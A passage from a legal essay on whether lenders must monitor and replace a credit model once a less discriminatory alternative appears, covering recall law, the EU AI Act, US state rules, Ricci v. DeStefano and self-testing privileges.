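The duty to recall is narrower. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. English law can go further. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), a judge held a car maker negligent for not recalling its Austin Allegros after it learned that wheels were coming off.

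Updating software costs closer to what a warning costs than what a recall does. The American Law Institute wrote its recall rule for goods that someone has to collect and repair, so its reasoning has little force when a developer can correct every copy overnight. A US court could therefore treat a failure to update as ordinary carelessness, but that would extend the existing rules. The new EU product directive expressly addresses updates.

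A firm that ignores later data may also owe more. In *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, Pasquale argues that firms should compensate people harmed by faulty data and pay punitive damages if they use such data repeatedly or wilfully. However, he cites Ross Koppel's research on "hold harmless" clauses, contract terms that protect vendors of health record software even after customers have repeatedly reported a fault. Such a clause may leave the hospital to bear the loss, but it does not normally bind a patient who never agreed to it.

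### Laws that require monitoring

The EU AI Act will make monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness or select them for jobs. A firm that develops such a system, even for its own use, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. If the firm has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a lending model could qualify.

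These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

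The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the Act took effect only if the system's design later changes significantly. A firm that leaves a flawed old model alone may therefore avoid duties it would take on by redesigning the model.

In the same amendment, the European Union made it easier to look for bias. Firms may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, if they cannot find and correct the bias with other data. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The amendment expressly does not require firms that merely use a high-risk system to look for bias. The deletion rule protects privacy, but it could also remove evidence that a later claimant needs, unless the firm keeps its aggregate results.

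Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*), but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

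Narrower US rules came into force earlier. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tools' selection rates within the past year. Colorado's insurance regulator requires life insurers to monitor predictive models that use outside consumer data. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim.

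### When changing the model is itself challenged

A lender that learns of h2's advantage may fear that switching will expose it to a claim like the one in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 Supreme Court case about promotion exams that New Haven's fire department discarded. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates.

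The Court held that the city had acted because of race, whatever its motive. Title VII permits this only if the employer has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court declined to make employers wait until they were certain of a violation, because hardly any would then correct a problem voluntarily. It also rejected a good-faith test, which it feared would encourage race-based decisions at the slightest sign of a disparity.

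The pass rates alone did not give New Haven a strong basis, even though they were far below the four-fifths benchmark. The city also needed strong evidence, which it lacked, that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The consultant that wrote the exams had offered detailed information on their validity, but the city had not asked for it. One suggested alternative was to raise the weight of the oral exam from 40% to 70%, but nobody had shown that this would identify good officers equally well.

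It is less clear whether *Ricci* applies to a firm that changes its model only for future applicants. The firm's best argument is that the Court was concerned with people who had already taken a test. The firefighters had studied for months, some at considerable expense, and the city took away results they had earned. A future mortgage applicant has not prepared for h1 and has no reason to expect the lender to use it. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of all races. Choosing h2 for next month's applicants looks much like designing a new test.

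An opponent would answer that h1 is no longer at the design stage, and that the lender is replacing it because of the sex of the people it approves. The people who lose from the change may also be identifiable. Of the later applicants, 1,000 men and 900 women would have received loans only under h1. A future applicant like them could run both models on his file and show that he would have received a mortgage if the lender had kept h1.

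Recent decisions give some support to the firm. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit upheld a selective school's new admissions policy, which opponents said the board had adopted to alter the school's racial balance. The new criteria were race-neutral and applied to future applicants, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The current administration is more hostile. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the CFPB maintains that reducing disparate-impact risk itself encourages or requires intentional discrimination.

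If *Ricci* does apply, the lender's position depends on when it switches. In month 4 it has a warning but probably not a strong basis in evidence. By month 8 it has an alternative that matched h1's accuracy and produced a smaller gap among 16,000 applicants. New Haven lacked that kind of evidence, although the lender's could still be disputed because repayment records are missing. The same data make it risky to keep h1 and safer to switch. The lender is most exposed between those months, when an early switch might lack a strong basis and a late one might look like a refusal to switch.

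The lender can reduce the danger by setting a date for reviewing its models, and rules for choosing between them, before it sees any results. It should also take care in making amends to people it has already refused. Offering loans only to women whom h2 would have approved would be open sex discrimination. The lender could instead offer loans to everyone whom only h2 would have approved, about 880 women and 800 men after eight months. It could do so without withdrawing a loan from anyone, an option that an employer with a fixed number of jobs does not have.

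A lender that keeps h1 could cite *Ricci* to argue that the law prevented it from switching, but it would find this harder to show than New Haven would, because the switch would affect only future applicants. The Supreme Court said that New Haven, if sued for using the exam results, could rely on a strong basis for believing that discarding them would have been unlawful. Even so, in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011), the Second Circuit let a Black firefighter challenge the weighting of the same exam.

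### Whether it pays not to look

If what a firm learns from monitoring makes it liable, the firm may prefer not to monitor. The strength of this incentive depends on the legal rule. Suppose one lender monitors h1, confirms h2's advantage at the end of month 8 and switches at the end of month 9. Another never monitors h1 and uses it for 24 months. At both lenders, h1 refuses 20 more women a month than h2 would.

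| The lender is liable for | Women it must compensate if it monitors | Women it must compensate if it never looks |
|---|---|---|
| Every month in which h2 was the better model | 180 | 480 |
| Only the months after it knew about h2 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the months after a careful lender would have known and switched | 0 | 300 |

A liability rule gives a firm a reason to stay ignorant only if liability depends on what the firm actually knew. Traditional disparate-impact law mostly avoids this problem because most of a claim does not depend on the firm's knowledge. But that incentive would exist if a court read "refuses" in Title VII to require that the firm knew of a less discriminatory alternative, and it would be stronger under the Justice Department's proposed test of likely intent.

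A firm may also stop looking because it no longer expects to be liable. The removal of disparate impact from the federal credit regulation offers some evidence of this. In their complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations describe the risk of liability as lenders' main incentive to test their models. One of the claimants, the statistical consultancy BLDS, alleges that clients have already cut spending on its services. Another, the testing software company SolasAI, says clients have paused their work with it, as reported in National Mortgage Professional's *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB’s ECOA Overhaul*.

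These are allegations by businesses that sell testing, and they don't show how much testing has fallen across the industry, or why. Lenders may see less risk in leaving a disparity alone, or they may fear that the CFPB will treat an attempt to reduce it as discrimination. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon the analysis, because disparate-impact liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The court is unlikely to settle the dispute soon, because the claimants did not ask it to suspend the rule and written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

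### Three ways to make firms look

Credit law already gives lenders an incentive to test their own compliance. Following an amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) introduced a privilege for lenders that do so voluntarily. The current version, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, prevents agencies and applicants from obtaining or using the results to prove a violation of the Act. If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps the privilege only by taking appropriate corrective action, which may include offering credit to people it wrongly refused.

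The privilege would give the mortgage lender little protection. It covers only tests that create information the lender could not get from its existing files, such as sending in fictitious applicants to see how staff treat them. The CFPB says expressly that a statistical analysis of existing loan files is not privileged, and rerunning h2 on old applications is that kind of analysis. A lender might claim the privilege for running invented applications through h1, but the results would not show how the model affects real applicants.

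The lender also loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its defence, and the privilege does not apply to a suit brought only under state law. Nor does it cover data collection that the law requires, so a new duty to monitor could narrow it further. To qualify, a test must be designed to check compliance with the Act. The CFPB's view is that the Act does not cover disparate impact, so it is doubtful that a test for disparate impact still qualifies.

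Congress could extend the privilege to statistical tests of models. That would encourage firms to run the tests, but it would also hide the evidence that a claimant needs most. A better version would protect the firm's analysis but let claimants obtain the underlying data and run their own. The requirement to correct violations would be essential, because without it a firm could confirm that h2 was better, keep using h1 and withhold the report.

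Liability for wilful blindness would punish the worst conduct, which is avoiding the data on purpose, but would not reach firms that simply never check. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A lender that cancelled its monthly reports after the fourth one showed h2 doing better might meet this test, but one that had never compared the models in use would not, because a tie in testing gave it no reason to think h2 was probably better.

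A duty to monitor deals with those firms directly, because it produces the last row of the table, where a lender that checks and acts promptly faces no claims and one that doesn't check faces 300. The duty need not be expensive where a firm already has an alternative model and can rerun it on applications it holds. But someone must decide which alternatives a firm has to keep comparing, how often it has to check and how quickly it has to act. A regulator could settle these points in advance, which would give firms more certainty than a court deciding afterwards. The drawback is that applicants harmed before a careful firm would have switched models could not use h2 to win compensation, though they might under a rule that ignores what the firm could have known.
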